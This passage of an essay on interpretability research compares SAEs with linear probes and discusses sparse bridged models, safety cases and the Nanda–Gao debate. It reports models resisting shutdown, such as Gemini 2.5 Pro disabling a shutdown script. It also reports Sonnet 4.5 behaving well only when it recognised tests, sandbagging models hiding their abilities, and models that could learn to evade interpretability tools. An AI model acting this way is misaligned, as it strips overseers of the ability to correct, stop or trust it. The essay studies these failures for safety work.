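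- an SAE with a description of each latent;
- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, a network trained to describe an activation in words.

All these types of tool had helped in auditing games, but here none improved the agent's predictions. This held for both target models and for agents built on models from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues even had another AI model optimise overnight how the agent used each tool, but the predictions still did not improve. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For edits that mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

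The experiment's task, predicting the effect of an edit, is not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the effect. The agents could also only read activations, not ablate them, so the experiment did not test circuit discovery, which uses ablation to find causes. The experiment still shows that success at finding planted behaviour is weak evidence that a tool can explain natural behaviour.

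### SAEs on a safety task

Google DeepMind had already tested SAEs on the practical task of recognising when a user is asking for help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that linear probes did this better. Probes are trained on labelled examples, which gives them an advantage on familiar data. The team had expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

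The training prompts included four jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to trick a model into helping, and the test prompts included two new ones. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the test prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the test prompts. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

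The SAE helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of its latents seemed to detect question marks, and it was among the most useful because the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well.

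Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE did worse. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single feature, or the SAE might have failed to find that feature. Linear probes also beat SAE latents on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data, where the features are known to exist. Imperfect SAEs on their own can therefore explain such a gap, although they may not fully explain the one in Gemma.

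Probes need labelled examples, so they cannot be trained to detect a goal that nobody has thought of. Nanda's team therefore still values SAEs for discovering the unexpected, and notes that researchers have used one to extract a hidden goal. The AuditBench results are less encouraging, because SAEs added little to the search for hidden behaviour in those tests.

### Reading goals from the model itself

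An interpretable-by-design model could make many of these tools unnecessary. If people could read how it chooses what to say, they could check whether it tells users something other than what it represents as true. This would protect people only if the model they examined was the one in use. If a company studied a sparse model but released a dense one, a hidden goal in the dense model could go unnoticed.

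The circuits would also have to cover much more complicated behaviour. When Gao and colleagues announced their paper on weight-sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how they would scale up to larger circuits, such as the circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". That circuitry presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

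Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well, and think people may need AI systems to understand them. Their circuit for closing quotation marks has 9 edges and took a researcher about a day to work out. At that rate, a circuit with 10,000 edges would take about 1,100 working days, or more than four years.

If AI systems were used to interpret larger readable models, someone would have to check their explanations. Khan and colleagues have already used models derived from RASP programs to grade AI agents that explain circuits. Larger readable models would therefore probably increase the need for small models whose workings are already known.

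### A sparse model for one dangerous topic

Gao and colleagues think OpenAI's plan to bridge a sparse model to a dense one on a narrow topic, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, could help developers argue that a frontier model is safe. Developers would avoid most of the cost of a fully sparse frontier model and could keep using the dense model.

For deception, the work might go as follows:

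1. Collect prompts on which the dense model sometimes deceives people, along with similar prompts on which it is honest.
2. Train the sparse model and the bridges to reproduce the dense model's computation on those prompts.
3. Prune the sparse model to find the circuit that separates honest answers from deceptive ones.
4. Change that circuit, translate the change into the dense model, and check that it becomes more or less honest as predicted.

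The first step is a serious obstacle because developers most need help with deception they haven't seen. Suppose the collected prompts are all about factual questions, but the dense model also lies about whether its code passed a test. The sparse model has never had to reproduce that behaviour, so its circuit may leave it out. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised a related worry that researchers might explain every small set of data separately but find no explanation that holds for all of them.

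Even on the right prompts, a sparse model could match the dense one without working the same way. So far, researchers have used bridges only to steer a dense model's choice of punctuation.

Researchers could test bridged sparse models with an auditing game. They would plant a deceptive behaviour in a small dense model, train a bridged sparse model on some of the situations that trigger it, and check whether the circuit they find predicts what the dense model does in the other triggering situations. If it didn't, the method would be unlikely to work on a frontier model, where nobody knows the behaviours in advance.

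### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that a system's risks are acceptably low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two concrete kinds for misaligned models, neither of which requires knowing the model's goals. An inability argument is that the model isn't capable of the harm in question. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

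Behavioural tests alone provide limited evidence for such arguments. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 10,000 tests. A developer who saw no failures therefore couldn't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 300 failures in every million uses. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

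Anthropic found that this assumption had failed when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

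This is one of the clearest cases in which interpretability has changed the result of a real safety assessment. The researchers did this without finding a circuit, and SAEs did no better than the simple direction. But if the direction also carried concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

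A model with a known answer would be well suited to that check. Researchers could train a small model to represent whether it is being tested, but without that information affecting its behavior. Subtracting the direction that represents being tested should then not change its behavior. If the model misbehaved anyway, the method would be producing false alarms.

Tests on known models could also supply the miss rates that a safety case needs, at least for simple circuits. Auditing games have not yet provided reliable miss rates. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities. The study had ten models and one team of auditors, which was too few to estimate how often each method works.

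Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. If two methods each miss 20% of hidden goals for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only 4%. But if both miss the same goals, the second method adds nothing. Test models could show whether different tools make the same mistakes.

Interpretable-by-design models could support more exact arguments. Suppose Guide Labs could prove that the remainder in its concept layer, the part of a token's score that belongs to no concept, never changes any score by more than $r$. Removing the remainder would then change the gap between two tokens' scores by at most $2r$, so whenever the top token leads by more than $2r$, the concepts alone would put it first. An SAE can't give this kind of guarantee, though the guarantee would cover only the last step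 of the computation, and many of the concepts have no names.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research plan for obtaining similar limits for ordinary networks. The plan is to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale and work out which fine details they can ignore. An explanation of a neural network would then come with a limit on how much the omitted details could matter.

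Neither test models with known mechanisms nor readable frontier models would complete a safety case. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the safeguards and the system's actual use match the case's assumptions.

### Whether there is a theory to find

The most ambitious use of readable models is to learn how models work in general. Gao and colleagues hope to do this with an interpretable model at the level of GPT-3. Compiled and semi-synthetic models can't reveal new mechanisms in this way, but they would still be useful for checking whether interpretability methods report mechanisms that aren't in the model, as pruning did on the nonsense pronoun task.

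The circuit that completes "Dursley" after "D" occurs in both small and large transformers. Researchers call its second part an induction head. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Knowledge of a small circuit can therefore be useful elsewhere, though in this case it improved the models' abilities and not their safety.

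In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a detailed theory of how AI models work is possible. They argue that the models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a frontier model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough to hold in mind. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

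In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers worked for months to find a group of components that seemed to perform one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models have shown the same weakness, since many failed when both names in a sentence had the same gender.

Short explanations don't always hide the exceptions. The bracket-counting circuit can be explained in a few sentences, yet studying it led Gao and colleagues to an unusual failure on very long lists that they might not otherwise have thought to test for. This is a small-scale example, and nobody knows whether the same will hold for behaviour that matters to safety.

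Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding and changing patterns of activity across many neurons. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is much like one of these patterns, and it was useful even though nobody knew how the model computed it.

### Judging tools by results on real models

Nanda's team has also given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, though it thinks some researchers should continue. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for a longer-term safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly measured how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. It now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing whether they were useful for something.

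It also advises researchers to try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

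This approach makes little use of the models in most known-circuit tests. Nanda's team thinks toy models, very small language models and specially constructed models are so artificial that their quirks may not generalise, and it wants stronger reasons for studying them. Tool rankings on *MIB*'s known model agree only weakly with those on GPT-2 small, which somewhat supports this view.

But a tool can also succeed on a real model for the wrong reason. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie, which might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. A test model with a known answer could expose this, because researchers would know which internal variable the detector should track. The best evidence for a tool would come from testing it on known models, to check that it finds what is there, and on real models,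 to check that this is useful.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the explanation pieced together from them may be wrong. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what the program is doing at every step. Full understanding would matter most when a deceptive model and an honest one behave identically.

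Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Future AI systems may be very different from today's, so a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. One commenter adds that if developers train a model against an interpretability tool, the model may learn to evade the tool. The commenter expects a deeper understanding to be harder to evade, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its signs.

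Gao's essay proposes to test explanations by substituting them for the parts of the model they describe and checking whether the model still works as before. Every current method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. Another commenter replies that even good approximate explanations are hard to get, partly because some components compensate when researchers remove others. The commenter suspects that the two sides disagree more about whether full understanding is a realistic goal than about which research to do.

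Part of the disagreement is about time. Nanda's team thinks very capable AI may arrive soon, which favours methods that already help with real models. Gao's programme, which starts with an interpretable GPT-1, would probably take longer to help.
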